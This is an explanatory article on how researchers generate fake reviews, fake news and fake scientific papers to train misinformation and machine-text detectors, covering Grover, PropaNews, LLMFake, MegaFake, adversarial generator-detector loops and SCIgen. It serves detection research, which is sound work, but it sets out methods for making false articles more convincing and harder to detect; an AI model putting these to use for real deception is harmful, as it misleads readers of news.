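# Generating deceptive text to train misinformation and machine-text detectors

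## Why researchers write fake text to train detectors

A text detector is a program that assigns a piece of writing to a class, as a spam filter does with email. Two kinds matter for online deception. A machine-text detector classifies a text by whether a person or a language model (a program that produces text word by word, like those behind chatbots) wrote it. A misinformation detector classifies a text by whether it is false or misleading, and neither classification depends on the other. "Misinformation" here has the broad sense used in *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which does not require intent to deceive.

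Most such detectors learn from examples. Developers give a program texts labeled with the right answers, and the program adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels as often as possible. It needs many examples of both classes because it learns the difference between them. In *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) trained a classifier to compare claims with evidence. Its accuracy was unstable below about 6,000 examples and kept rising, but more and more slowly, as they added more.

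Labelled deceptive text is harder to find than genuine text, so researchers produce their own. They used to pay people to write it, but since 2019 they have generated much of it with language models.

### Two separate tasks

Suppose that a town council has voted to keep its library open. Four texts about the vote might then appear:

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | A reporter who sat through the meeting writes that the library will stay open. | A resident writes on a blog that the council voted to close the library. |
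| Written by a machine | A language model turns the minutes into a short news item: the library will stay open. | A language model produces a news item under the headline "Council votes to close library". |

A machine-text detector should tell machine-written text from human-written text, and a misinformation detector should tell fake news from real news, but research has often confused the two tasks. Su, Cardie and Nakov (2023), in *Adapting Fake News Detection to the Era of Large Language Models*, found that earlier work assumed either that people had written all the news or that all machine-written news was fake. The second assumption was arguably reasonable when few people except propagandists had a reason to generate news articles, but reputable agencies now use language models to draft accurate reports. When Su and colleagues trained a detector on real news written by people and fake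 news written only by machines, it classified most human-written fake news as real, because it had learned to detect machine writing instead of fake news.

Some datasets cover only authorship, even when their creators are concerned about misinformation. For *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Text Detection*, Roy, Singh and colleagues (2025) had six language models generate texts from the abstracts of New York Times articles. The dataset contains 73,193 texts, including the originals, and each label shows which model, if any, wrote the text. Nobody checked whether the machine versions were accurate, so a detector trained on them can't learn directly to tell true text from false.

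### Why real examples are scarce

Platforms remove much deceptive text before researchers can collect it. Social media studies usually collect posts some time after people wrote them. Because platforms often forbid sharing the posts, research teams share lists of identifiers that others use to download them again. For *The Impact of Data Persistence Bias on Social Media Studies* (2023), Elmas tried in October 2021 to download tweets from Twitter that the Internet Archive had saved as they appeared. Twitter still had 61% of a random sample from 2020, but 15% of the tweets about QAnon, a conspiracy theory whose promoters it had suspended by the tens of thousands. Websites also disappear. *Elevating Cyber Threat Intelligence against Disinformation Campaigns with LLM-based Concept Extraction* (2025) describes a collection of 12,155 fake news items from 43 campaigns, some of which are probably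 underrepresented because few of their pages were still reachable.

To train a machine-text detector, researchers need to know whether a person or a machine wrote each text, but that information is often missing. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that a commercial detector flagged about 9% of 186,000 newspaper articles from the summer of 2025 as partly or wholly machine-written. In a manual check of 200 flagged articles, 96.5% of the authors and 94% of the publishers had not disclosed any AI use. The detector's flags would make poor training labels, because a new detector trained on them would copy the old one's mistakes. The same information is missing for propaganda. *Beyond speculation* (2025) described the extent of language-model misuse in disinformation as still unknown in March 2025, and set out to estimate it, again with detectors.

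Training a misinformation detector is difficult because it is hard to get a reliable verdict on many claims. Professional fact-checkers usually agree when they check the same claim. *"Fact-checking" fact checkers* (Lee, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) identified 749 claims that had been checked by both Snopes and PolitiFact, two American fact-checking sites. The paper's appendix lists 228 with conflicting ratings, but only one real conflict remained after the researchers allowed for small differences between the rating scales. However, those 749 were only about 6% of the claims they compared, and many claims in circulation are too vague for any verdict. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (Thibault, Curtis and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 75 datasets, gives the example "The senator said the earth is flat", which can't be judged true or false until someone names the senator.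 The researchers asked eight experts to judge samples from 29 collections of claims. All eight found at least half of the claims impossible to assess without a web search, and many claims remained impossible to assess even with one.

To label articles with less work, some dataset builders give every article its publisher's rating, a method that *Yesterday's News* (2024) lists alongside labeling single claims and articles. This yields tens of thousands of labels at once, but some are wrong because an unreliable site can print a true story.

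A new campaign makes all of this harder because defenders start with no known examples of it. *Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers et al., 2019), which introduced the fake-news generator Grover, describes a defender with unlimited real news but few fakes from any particular adversary. When a platform blocks an account, the account's old stories become training data, but the adversary's next account has not yet supplied any. Fact-checkers also have little evidence to check fresh news against. *Towards Real-Time Fake News Detection under Evidence Scarcity* (2025) presents a benchmark built from articles published between June 2024 and September 2025. Researchers searched for evidence on a sample of 100 items and found nothing reliable for 37% of them, about twice the share in older benchmarks. A language model created the benchmark's fakes by altering names, places, dates and facts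 in real reports.

Researchers who generate the text themselves avoid most of these obstacles, because they already know which texts are false and what wrote them. *Angry but Accurate* (2026) says the main advantage is that this reduces manual annotation, but notes that commercial language models often refuse to write fake news. For *BharatGather* (2026), a dataset on Indian public events, researchers used an openly available model to write a true and a false version of each fact-checked report, partly to balance the two classes. *TeleTwin* (2026) planted synthetic propaganda campaigns in real Telegram data. The researchers invented the campaigns' topics, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to a campaign and created no disinformation about real people.

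Text generated to train detectors may not resemble real misinformation. *MisSynth* (2025), which uses generated examples of fallacious health arguments, warns that synthetic text tends to be templated and unnatural, and that a detector may become good at catching generated misinformation while missing real misinformation, which is more varied.

### How researchers score a detector

A small invented example illustrates the usual measures. A detector gives each of six texts a score between 0 and 1, where a higher score means "more likely fake". The three fakes get 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the three genuine texts get 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The user sets the threshold at 0.5, so the detector flags the two fakes and one genuine text that score above it.

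Accuracy is the share of all texts that the detector classifies correctly, here four of six, or 67%. The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of fakes that it flags, here two of three. The false positive rate is the share of genuine texts that it wrongly flags, here one of three. If the user raises the threshold to 0.8, the detector flags only the fake at 0.9. Accuracy stays at 67%, but the true positive rate drops to one in three and the false positive rate to zero. A newspaper that wants to avoid false accusations would therefore choose the higher threshold, while a platform that wants to catch as many fakes as possible would choose the lower one, even though both give the same accuracy.

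AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures a detector's performance across all thresholds. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine text, so it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The six texts make nine pairs of one fake and one genuine text. The fake at 0.9 outscores all three genuine texts, and the fakes at 0.6 and 0.4 outscore two each, so the AUROC is 7/9, or about 0.78.

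Accuracy also depends on the mix of classes. In Roy and colleagues' test set, 1,558 texts are human and 9,405 are machine-written, so a program that labeled every text machine-written would be 86% accurate without being able to tell the two apart. The false positive rate does not have this weakness, but where fakes are rare, even a low rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

### Paid writers, 2011 to 2018

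Online reviews were an early case, because a convincing fake review looks like any other review. *Estimating the Prevalence of Deception in Online Review Communities* (2012) gives the lack of trusted labels as one reason nobody had measured how common fakes were. Some earlier researchers had used duplicate reviews as stand-ins for labeled fakes. Duplicates are probably deceptive, but they aren't typical of fake reviews, and plagiarism software can already find them.

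Ott, Choi and colleagues (2011), in *Finding Deceptive Opinion Spam by Any Stretch of the Imagination*, commissioned fake hotel reviews. Through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, they paid 400 people in the United States one dollar each to write a favourable review of one of 20 Chicago hotels. They gave each writer the hotel's name and website, and asked them to imagine that they worked in its marketing department and had to pose as a guest. Collecting 400 usable reviews took about two weeks. For genuine reviews, the researchers started with 6,977 TripAdvisor reviews of the same hotels. They kept only five-star reviews in English, and discarded very short ones and those by first-time reviewers, who are more likely to be spammers. From the remaining 2,124, they chose 400 that matched the fake reviews in length. The researchers knew that the commissioned reviews were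 fake, but had to rely on this filtering to assume that the TripAdvisor reviews were genuine.

Three student volunteers read 80 genuine and 80 fake reviews from the set. Their accuracies were 62%, 57% and 53%, and the researchers could not rule out that two of the three were guessing. The students mostly took the reviews to be genuine. The most accurate student caught 29 of the 80 fakes (a true positive rate of 36%) and wrongly flagged 10 of the 80 genuine reviews (a false positive rate of 12.5%). If only 10 in every 1,000 reviews were fake, a reader with those rates would catch about four of them and wrongly flag about 124 genuine ones.

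The best classifier was 89.8% accurate on hotels it had not seen in training. It added up weights for individual words, pairs of neighbouring words, and counts of words from psychological categories. Concrete and spatial words such as "bathroom", "floor" and "small" counted towards a genuine review, while "husband", "vacation" and "I" counted towards a fake one. Ott and colleagues connect this with research suggesting that liars struggle to invent spatial detail. The team later added 400 fake and 400 genuine negative reviews. *Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (2021) reports that human readers did slightly better on the negative fakes, at 61% compared with 57% for the positive ones. Neither collection establishes whether reviews written by strangers for one dollar resemble those that hotels secretly commission.

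Pérez-Rosas, Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) applied the method to news in *Automatic Detection of Fake News*. They took 240 excerpts from mainstream American news sites, 40 in each of six subjects from sports to politics, and checked the facts by hand. Then 240 Mechanical Turk workers each rewrote one excerpt as a fake of similar length, keeping the names and imitating a journalist's style. The published abstract reports accuracy of up to 76%. The 2017 preprint reports 78%, from a classifier that used only readability measures, such as word length and sentence complexity. Two human readers scored 71% and 70%.

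The preprint also reports an early case in which high scores on commissioned text did not carry over to published stories. The team had gathered a companion set of 100 false and 100 true celebrity stories from magazines and gossip sites. Classifiers trained on one set and tested on the other got between 51% and 61% right. The readability classifier, which did best on the commissioned fakes, fell to 51% on the celebrity stories and labeled nearly all of them legitimate. The two sets differed in both subject and source, so the test cannot separate the effect of paid writers from that of celebrity gossip.

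FEVER, short for Fact Extraction and VERification, is far larger and has a different task. A detector has to check each of its 185,445 claims, which are single sentences averaging about nine words, against Wikipedia. Thorne and colleagues employed 50 trained annotators. An annotator received a sentence from one of roughly 50,000 popular pages, wrote simple factual claims based on it, and then altered them in six ways, by paraphrasing a claim, negating it, replacing something in it with a similar thing, replacing something with a dissimilar thing, making it more general, or making it more specific. Some altered claims were still true. In a separate stage, annotators who did not know the source sentence labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and marked any sentences they used as evidence. The researchers later checked 227 examples and found that 91% had both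 the correct label and the correct evidence.

The baseline system fetched the five Wikipedia pages closest to a claim, picked five sentences, and decided whether they supported the claim, refuted it, or did neither. It chose the right label for 50.9% of test claims, compared with about 33% for guessing. Accuracy fell to 31.9% when the system also had to supply correct evidence for its supported and refuted verdicts. Finding the evidence was the main weakness, because the component that chose the label scored 81% on the development data when given the right sentences.

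In Thibault and colleagues' survey, both FEVER and the 240 crowd-written news fakes passed a test for single words that predict the label too well. Most of their items were also specific enough to judge, which was not true of most of the claim datasets. The same survey reports that GPT-4, without searching the web, reached about 89% on FEVER in F1, a score that averages recall with precision (the share of a detector's flags that are right). So careful commissioning can produce clean data, though later researchers found phrases in FEVER's claims that gave away the label. Commissioning is also slow, as the news fakes took five days to collect and came to about 32,000 words, which a language model can now produce in minutes.

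### How a language model produces text

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns a probability to every token that might come next. A separate procedure picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities the model assigned to each of its tokens. Because the pick usually involves chance, a model can produce many different articles from the same headline, which makes it useful for filling a training set.

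The method for picking tokens affects the text more than one might expect. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), Holtzman, Buys and colleagues compared several methods using GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI had announced that year. When they searched for the most likely passage overall, the output was bland and fell into loops, because each repetition of a phrase made the next more probable. Human writing is less predictable. When they instead drew every token at random according to its probability, the text drifted into nonsense. Each of the tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens has a tiny probability, but together they come up often enough to make a passage incoherent.

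The usual remedies adjust the probabilities of the candidate words or remove some of them before one is drawn. Suppose that after "The hotel room was" a model gives "clean" a probability of 50%, "small" 25%, "quiet" 15%, "damp" 8% and "Tuesday" 2%.

The temperature, t, controls how strongly the draw favours likely words. The procedure divides each word's raw score from the model by t before turning the scores into probabilities. When t is below 1, likely words become even more probable and the text becomes more predictable and repetitive. At t = 0.5, for example, "clean" rises to about 73% and "Tuesday" falls to about 0.1%. Raising t above 1 makes unlikely words more probable.

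Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number k of the most likely words and discards the rest. With k = 2, it keeps only "clean" and "small" and scales their probabilities up to 67% and 33%. Its weakness is that it uses the same k at every position in the text. A small k makes the prose dull after phrases like "The hotel room was", which dozens of words could follow, but a large k allows errors after phrases like "the United States of", where hardly any word but "America" fits.

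Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced as nucleus sampling, fixes the share of probability instead of the number of words. It keeps the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, "clean", "small" and "quiet" reach exactly 90%, so the model draws from those three, with chances of 56%, 28% and 17%. The set shrinks to a single word when that word has nearly all the probability, and can grow to about a thousand when the probability is spread widely. In Holtzman and colleagues' tests, top-p text was closest to human text in predictability and scored best on a combined measure of quality and variety. Zellers and colleagues used it for Grover's articles after it produced better and harder-to-detect text than top-k in early trials.

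## Producing fake news articles

GPT-2 can continue any opening a user types, but the user has little control over what follows, and the opening is still human writing. Zellers and colleagues expected propagandists and clickbait sites to want whole articles written to their specifications, so they built Grover, a model that could generate them. Grover treats a news article as five fields: the domain (the website that publishes it), the date, the authors, the headline and the body. A user supplies some of the fields and the model writes others. The domain influences the style, so a user can request a story in the style of the New York Times.

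### How Grover writes an article

Grover models the joint probability of an article's five fields, p(domain, date, authors, headline, body). A model trained only with the headline before the body could write a body for a headline but not a headline for a finished body. Training on every possible order would solve this, but five fields can be ordered in 120 ways.

Zellers and colleagues instead used one standard order, given above, and randomly split the fields of each training article into two groups. The model processes the first group and then the second, each in the standard order. Since each field can fall into either group, there are only 2⁵ = 32 ways to split them. When the body is in the first group and the headline is in the second, the model learns to generate a headline for a finished body. Zellers and colleagues also dropped each field with a probability of 10%, and dropped everything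 except the body 35% of the time, so that the model could handle cases where a user leaves fields out.

Special tokens mark the start and end of each field. To write a field, the program puts that field's start token after the known fields and samples from the model until it produces the end token. In the paper's main example, an adversary supplies a domain, a date and a headline claiming a link between vaccines and autism. Grover writes the body, then makes up an author, and finally replaces the headline with one that fits the body better.

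No large collection of news with these fields existed, so the researchers built one, called RealNews, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They kept pages from the 5,000 news domains that Google News indexed, extracted the text and fields with an existing program, and removed duplicates, which left 120 gigabytes. They used pages collected from December 2016 to March 2019 for training and articles published in April 2019 for testing. "Real" here means that a news site published the article. The researchers did not select articles for accuracy, and some of the sites publish articles that software fills in from templates.

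Grover has the same architecture as GPT-2 and comes in three sizes: Base, with 124 million parameters (adjustable weights), Large, with 355 million, and Mega, with 1.5 billion. Training Mega took two weeks and cost about $25,000, and collecting the data cost another $10,000. Given all the other fields, Mega had a perplexity of 8.7 on the April articles, roughly equivalent to choosing among nine equally likely tokens at each step. Without the other fields, perplexity was 0.6 to 0.9 points higher, depending on the model's size. GPT-2 models the size of Base and Large had perplexities more than five points higher than their Grover counterparts, possibly because their training text included much besides news.

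### How readers rated the articles

For the human ratings, Grover-Mega generated articles to match the fields of existing ones. The existing articles came from seven mainstream sites, including the Guardian and Reuters, and five sites that the researchers chose for spreading misinformation or propaganda, including Infowars and Natural News. This gave four categories of 100 articles each: human-written news, machine-written news, human-written propaganda and machine-written propaganda. Three Mechanical Turk workers rated each article from 1 to 3 on whether its style was consistent, whether its content made sense, and whether it read as if it came from a trustworthy source.

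Grover's mainstream news scored lower than the originals, but its propaganda scored higher. The average trustworthiness score was 2.19 for the human-written propaganda and 2.42 for Grover's, a statistically significant difference. Grover might have scored higher by ignoring the propaganda headlines and writing more sober articles, so the researchers also checked how well each body matched its headline. The human articles scored 2.85 out of 3 and Grover's scored 2.64, so the model had mostly kept to the subject.

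These ratings are better evidence about an article's tone than about whether readers believe it. Zellers and colleagues note that the trustworthiness question emphasizes style. In their example pair of articles on water fluoridation, the human version came from Natural News and scored 1.7 for trustworthiness. Grover wrote its version in the more respectable style of the Huffington Post. Grover's article is not very coherent as propaganda, because it opens by praising fluoride as a "gold standard" in tooth care and then argues against it.

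The ratings also don't show whether the articles were false. In another published example, Grover received the headline of a genuine Guardian story about a planned festival of Britain and wrote an article about a political conference, with made-up quotations from well-known politicians. The raters gave it full marks for style and content. Such an article very likely contains falsehoods, but no one checked it for them, and any single sentence could be true by accident. For their detection experiments, the researchers had Grover write new body text for 10,000 articles from April 2019 and labeled the results "machine", which is certain to be correct but records only authorship.

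Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain ran similar tests with news text from GPT-2. They reported in Foreign Affairs in August 2019 that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine New York Times articles. They later compared three sizes of the model on a credibility scale that ran to 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72, and the 1.5-billion version 6.91, so the last doubling in size added little. *All the News That's Fit to Fabricate* (2020), which Kreps and McCain wrote with Miles Brundage, reports that readers were largely unable to tell the machine's stories from human ones. Readers' party loyalties affected how credible they found a story, but reading it did little to change their views on policy. Most later work on generated fakes does not test whether stories that pass as news also persuade readers.

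### Changing one sentence of a true article

Zellers and colleagues mentioned, but did not study, the threat of an adversary changing a few sentences in a human-written article. Much real disinformation looks like this. Huang, McKeown and Nakov (2022), in *Faking Fake News for Real Fake News Detection*, examined about 40 articles with false claims from untrustworthy sites. More than 55% of them mixed false information with true, and in each of those, all but one or two claims were accurate. About a third used propaganda techniques, such as emotional wording. Articles that Grover generates from scratch contain far more false content, so Huang and colleagues designed a generator that leaves most of a true article unchanged.

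Their program first removes the most important sentence, which is the one a summarization model scores as most likely to belong in a summary. BART, a language model that uses the text on both sides of a gap, then writes a replacement. Grover-style generators use only the text before the gap, and when the researchers made them replace a single sentence, the result often did not fit the text that followed.

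A replacement can be fluent and still be true. Suppose that the missing sentence is "The council voted to keep the library open", and BART fills the gap with "The library will stay open". The article has changed but contains nothing false. To discourage this, Huang and colleagues used an entailment model, a classifier that estimates the probability that one sentence follows from another. During training, BART produces two candidates for each gap, one by top-p sampling and one by always taking the likeliest next token. Each candidate gets a reward equal to minus the probability that it follows from the original sentence:

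r(candidate) = −P(original entails candidate)

If the likeliest candidate is "The library will stay open", with an entailment probability of 0.9, its reward is −0.9. If the sampled candidate is "The council voted to close the library", with a probability of 0.1, its reward is −0.1. The training loss is

−[r(sampled) − r(likeliest)] × log P(sampled)

The difference in rewards is positive, at 0.8, so training makes the sampled sentence more probable. If the sampled sentence had been the one that followed from the original, the difference would have been negative and training would have made that sentence less probable. The researchers added this loss, with a small weight, to BART's ordinary task of restoring missing sentences. The share of replacements that followed from the original fell from 7.8% to 3.2%, and a final filter removed the rest of these.

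A sentence can pass the entailment test and still be true. "The mayor chaired the meeting" would pass because it does not follow from "The council voted to keep the library open", but it may well be true. Huang and colleagues therefore had about 400 Mechanical Turk workers look for evidence in trustworthy news media, and kept only the replacements that workers marked as inaccurate. Individual workers agreed with the majority verdict about 80% of the time. Workers had to choose "inaccurate" if they found no supporting evidence, and to treat a quotation as accurate only if the person had used exactly those words. Some of the sentences labeled false may therefore be true statements that no newspaper reported. Even so, few generated news datasets have been checked this directly.

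The program also added propaganda to some of the fakes. For an appeal to authority, it made up a supporting statement from a named expert or from someone already in the article. For loaded language, it inserted an emotional adjective or adverb, such as "deadly" before "clashes". The dataset, PropaNews, has 2,256 articles, half of them real. Of the fakes, 30% contain an appeal to authority, 30% contain loaded language, and 40% have only the false sentence. The source articles came from outlets such as the New York Times and the Guardian and covered 17 major news events.

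Mechanical Turk workers rated 100 of the fakes slightly more plausible than 100 articles that Grover generated from the same material (2.25 versus 2.15 out of 3). Huang and colleagues put more weight on whether a detector trained on the fakes could recognize human-written fake news. They trained two detectors, one based on Grover and one on RoBERTa (a language model that researchers often adapt for classification), and tested them on articles that PolitiFact and Snopes had assessed. The table gives the AUROC.

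| Detector | Test articles | Trained on the best earlier generated data | Trained on PropaNews |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | PolitiFact | 0.577 | 0.653 |
| Grover | PolitiFact | 0.528 | 0.604 |
| RoBERTa | Snopes | 0.484 | 0.530 |
| Grover | Snopes | 0.505 | 0.541 |

The gains are consistent, at 3.6 to 7.7 percentage points, but they start from a very low base. The paper's abstract calls them gains in F1, but they match the differences in AUROC. On the Snopes articles, even the better detector ranked a fake above a genuine article only 54% of the time. The RoBERTa detector's score on PolitiFact fell to 0.604 without human checking and to 0.618 without both kinds of propaganda. Removing the propaganda hardly changed its score on Snopes.

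The researchers enlarged the unchecked version of the dataset up to tenfold, but this did not close the gap, and performance on PolitiFact stopped improving at about five times the original size. They concluded that their fakes still differed clearly from human-written ones, probably in style and intent. The detector's lack of access to recent events was also part of the problem. It correctly classified 69% of PolitiFact's fake articles from before 2019 and 52% of later ones.

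*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2024) also starts from true articles, but has a language model write two summaries of each, one accurate and one containing misinformation. The researchers can specify the amount and type of misinformation. Because a machine wrote both summaries, a detector can't tell them apart by recognizing machine writing. The labels are still correct only if the model followed its instructions, and models also make mistakes in summaries that are supposed to be accurate.

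The shortage of evidence about fresh news also affects these labels. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write 4,392 short claims about 737 news events from November 2025, split roughly equally among real, fake and ambiguous claims. People then checked the claims against dated evidence and corrected them. Using evidence from up to three days after an event, they could confirm 1,443 claims as fake. Using only the evidence available three days before it, they could confirm 348, and 3,698 of all the claims counted as ambiguous. Although *LiveFact* is a test set rather than a training set, the same difficulty applies to any dataset in which a model alters fresh news. The builders may know that a sentence departs from a report without yet knowing that it is false.

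### Starting from a story that is already false

A simpler way to produce a false article is to have a language model rework a story that fact-checkers have already rejected. Chen and Shu (2023) did this for much of LLMFake, the dataset in *Can LLM-Generated Misinformation Be Detected?* They took false stories about politics, celebrities and COVID-19 from three existing collections. ChatGPT and six openly available models then paraphrased the stories, rewrote them in a more convincing style, or expanded their opening sentences into new articles. Each model produced 587 items by each method, about 12,300 in all.

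ChatGPT also produced smaller sets by four other methods. It altered true political articles to introduce six kinds of error, such as outdated information or a missing fact. It wrote misinformation of its own choosing, and misinformation of a specified type on a specified subject. It also wrote ordinary news on request, and tended to make up names, dates and figures in it. In these 2023 tests, ChatGPT mostly refused to write misinformation from scratch.

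Ten Mechanical Turk workers with no special training then marked items as factual or nonfactual, judging only from the text. The table shows the average share of items they correctly marked as nonfactual.

| What the model started from | What it produced | Share caught by readers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (human-written fakes, for comparison) | – | 40.7% |
| A false article | A paraphrase | 38.4% |
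| A false article | The same story in a more convincing style | 24.2% |
| The opening of a false article | A full news article | 21.4% |
| A true article | A version with a chosen kind of error | 34.3% |
| A subject and a type of misinformation | A new false text | 33.2% |
| A general request for misinformation | A new false text | 21.8% |
| A request for news | A story with unintended errors | 9.6% |

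Paraphrasing made almost no difference, but the restyled and expanded stories were clearly harder to catch than the human-written originals. Because the same people judged both versions, this is fairly good evidence that a model can make a false story more convincing without changing its message. The percentages themselves are less informative because LLMFake contains no factual items. A reader who marked everything as false would have scored 100%, and there is no false positive rate to compare with the scores. Readers who tend to trust anything that looks like news will score low, and the ten readers' scores on the human-written fakes varied widely, from 29% to 56%.

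The certainty of the labels also varies from row to row. A faithful paraphrase of a false story is false. Chen and Shu tested faithfulness by plotting numerical representations of the texts' meaning, and found that the generated and original stories mostly overlapped. The two sets are therefore similar overall, but a single paraphrase could still have dropped the false claim. An expanded article contains many new details that no fact-checker has seen. The label is least certain for the ordinary news, which is labeled false only because a model without current information is expected to get details wrong. Readers caught fewer than one in ten of these stories, perhaps because the only sign was often a wrong date or name they would have had to look up.

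For language models too, the machine versions were only sometimes harder to detect. With a simple instruction, GPT-4 caught 48.6% of the human-written political fakes but only 22.0% of the articles expanded from them. On celebrity stories, it caught about 4% of the human-written fakes and about 5% of the machine versions. Its detection rate on the human-written celebrity fakes was already so low that restyling them could hardly reduce it further.

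### Generating fakes by type of deception

Wang, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *MegaFake*, combined several of these methods on a much larger scale. They started from FakeNewsNet, a collection of true and false articles about politics and celebrities, and used two models, GLM and Llama. The dataset contains 129,085 fake items and 41,706 legitimate ones. (The paper's text gives these totals for each model, but its own breakdown shows that they cover both together.) Each fake belongs to one of four categories:

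- **Sheep's clothing:** the model changes the style of an article but keeps its content. It makes false stories sound professional and true stories sound sensational.
- **Content manipulation:** the model changes events, statements or numbers in a true article.
- **Information blending:** the model merges a true and a false article on a similar subject.
- **Narrative generation:** the model writes a story from a short message.

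The legitimate items are also machine-written. Some are polished versions of true articles, and others combine two true articles into one.

Wang and colleagues tie each kind of fake to a theory from social psychology. The elaboration likelihood model, for example, holds that people in a hurry judge a message by cues such as its apparent source, which would explain why they overlook small factual changes. The theories help make the dataset varied, but the researchers did not test whether readers are deceived in the ways the theories predict. Human reviewers instead checked 1,708 items for other qualities. Annotators rated 96% as fluent and 99% as free of toxic language, and student reviewers found that 89% met standards of quality and appropriateness.

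A more basic problem is that the "sheep's clothing" category labels true stories fake when they are rewritten in a sensational style. The category has 15,729 celebrity items from each model, while the content-manipulation category, which uses only true articles, has up to 11,945. If each source article was used once, as the counts suggest, about three-quarters of the celebrity items in "sheep's clothing" are restyled true stories. A detector trained on them would learn that emotional writing is false. A blended article could also be mislabeled if it kept the true parts and lost the false ones.

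An automated check for unintended errors flagged about 9% of the items it examined. It covered the restyled, blended and legitimate items, but not the two categories in which the model itself has to introduce the falsehood. Errors in the legitimate items matter because a polished article with a wrong figure is false news labeled "legitimate".

The generated fakes also read differently from human ones. Their sentences average 23 words, compared with 15 in FakeNewsNet's human-written fakes, and emotional words make up 2.1% of the text instead of 5.4%. Wang and colleagues trained six conventional detectors on machine-written versions of FakeNewsNet's celebrity stories and tested them on the originals. Accuracy was between 50% and 52%, about the same as guessing, even though the subject and source were the same. The researchers suggest that the differences in writing help explain the low accuracy.

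To compare MegaFake with seven other collections of machine-generated fake news, the researchers trained detectors on 2,000 items from each collection and tested them on a separate set that Su and colleagues had built. The detectors trained on MegaFake scored highest. The best reached an F1 of 0.90, against 0.87 for the same detector trained on the next-best collection. Training on fakes made by varied methods seems to help detectors recognize generated fakes from other sources. MegaFake covers a narrow range of subjects, however, and Wang and colleagues expect detectors trained only on politics and celebrity news to do worse on health, finance or science.

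### Generators that learn from a detector

All the datasets so far are fixed once built, but people who spread false news can change their methods when a detector starts to catch them. Wei and colleagues observe that attacks increasingly separate the deceptive meaning of a text from the surface cues that detectors use. In 2019, Zellers and colleagues tried to make detection harder by generating more articles than they needed and selecting a subset, but this did not work well for very long texts. In newer systems, the generator revises its text in response to the detector's feedback.

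In *A Symbolic Adversarial Learning Framework for Evolving Fake News Generation and Detection* (2025), the detector holds a debate about whether a story is fake. A language model reads the record of the debate and lists the logical and factual gaps that revealed the story was fake. It turns the list into suggestions and revises the generator's instructions, and the generator writes a new version. This imitates ordinary training, except that the error and the adjustment are written in words. The generator earns a reward for a story that escapes detection and stays close in meaning to the original.

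If a generator corrects every factual error that a detector finds, it may produce a true article that is still labeled fake. Requiring the article to stay close in meaning to the original makes this less likely, but a similarity score can miss a small correction that makes a false claim true, such as a different number or an added "not".

*The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu et al., 2026) used repeated revision to fabricate evidence for false claims. GPT-4.1 first wrote false claims based on trustworthy news articles, at three levels of difficulty. Easy claims contradict known facts, medium ones mix accurate context with made-up details, and hard ones stay close to the source but change its logic or leave out something essential. Separate copies of the model then drafted supporting evidence, reviewed it for conflicts with well-known facts, and rewrote it. The researchers made 4,800 items in eight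 subject areas, including health, technology and sports. Experts rated the evidence 3.79 out of 5 for credibility and judged 89.5% of it credible.

This is stronger evidence of deceptive quality than a detector's failure alone, because people with relevant knowledge read the results. Subtler items are also harder to label. A hard claim may contain no false statement and mislead only by omission, so anyone checking it has to compare it with the source article. Wan and colleagues used the collection to test whether language models would come to treat false claims as true, and did not train a detector on it.

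*RADAR* (2026) trains a detector in rounds. Its generator changes facts in news stories, and both the generator and the detector can consult genuine news articles retrieved by a search component. The detector returns a written diagnosis rather than just a score, the generator uses it to refine the fake, and the refined fakes become new training examples for the detector. Retrieval gives the labels a firmer basis than style would, because a changed fact can contradict a retrieved article. It helps less with a new story that no other outlet has covered.

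The detector generally improved from round to round. To check whether it had only learned patterns specific to the generator it trained against, the researchers also tested it on fake news from a generator not used in training. It improved there too, which they describe as initial evidence of learning beyond the one generator. However, these test articles were also machine-generated, and the training rewards the generator for fakes that get past a detector, which may not be the ones that would convince a reader.

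## Producing fake scientific abstracts and papers

Fake scientific papers are older than language models. A free program has generated nonsense papers since 2005, and some reached the databases of major publishers. The detectors researchers built in response already relied on generated examples.

### SCIgen and its detectors

Jeremy Stribling, Max Krohn and Dan Aguayo, graduate students at MIT, wrote SCIgen to produce random computer-science papers with graphs, figures and citations. They aimed for amusement rather than coherence, according to the project's page, MIT CSAIL's *SCIgen*, but they also used the program to test conferences they suspected of having very low standards. MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade* reports that one such conference, WMSCI 2005, accepted a SCIgen paper without reviewing it and rejected another.

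SCIgen fills in templates using handwritten grammar rules, each of which replaces a placeholder with words or further placeholders. One template listed in *Detection of computer generated papers in scientific literature*, by Labbé, Labbé and Portet, amounts to "The [activity] is a [adjective] [problem]", and the program picks each filler at random. If there were 50 activities, 20 adjectives and 10 problems, this template alone would produce 10,000 different sentences from the same 80 fillers.

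This repetition makes the papers easy for software to recognize. In stretches of 10,000 words, Labbé and colleagues counted on average 1,539 different words in SCIgen papers and 2,178 in real computer-science papers. SCIgen's sentences were also shorter and more uniform. To compare whole texts, the researchers measured how differently two texts use each word:

distance(A, B) = Σ |count in A − count in B| / (words in A + words in B)

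If one text is longer, its word counts are first scaled down to the length of the other. For example, "the router sends a packet" and "the router drops a frame" have ten words in total, four of which occur in only one of the sentences, so the distance is 0.4. Texts with no words in common have a distance of 1. The average distance between SCIgen papers and real ones was 0.62, and the SCIgen papers clustered together as if a single author had written them all.

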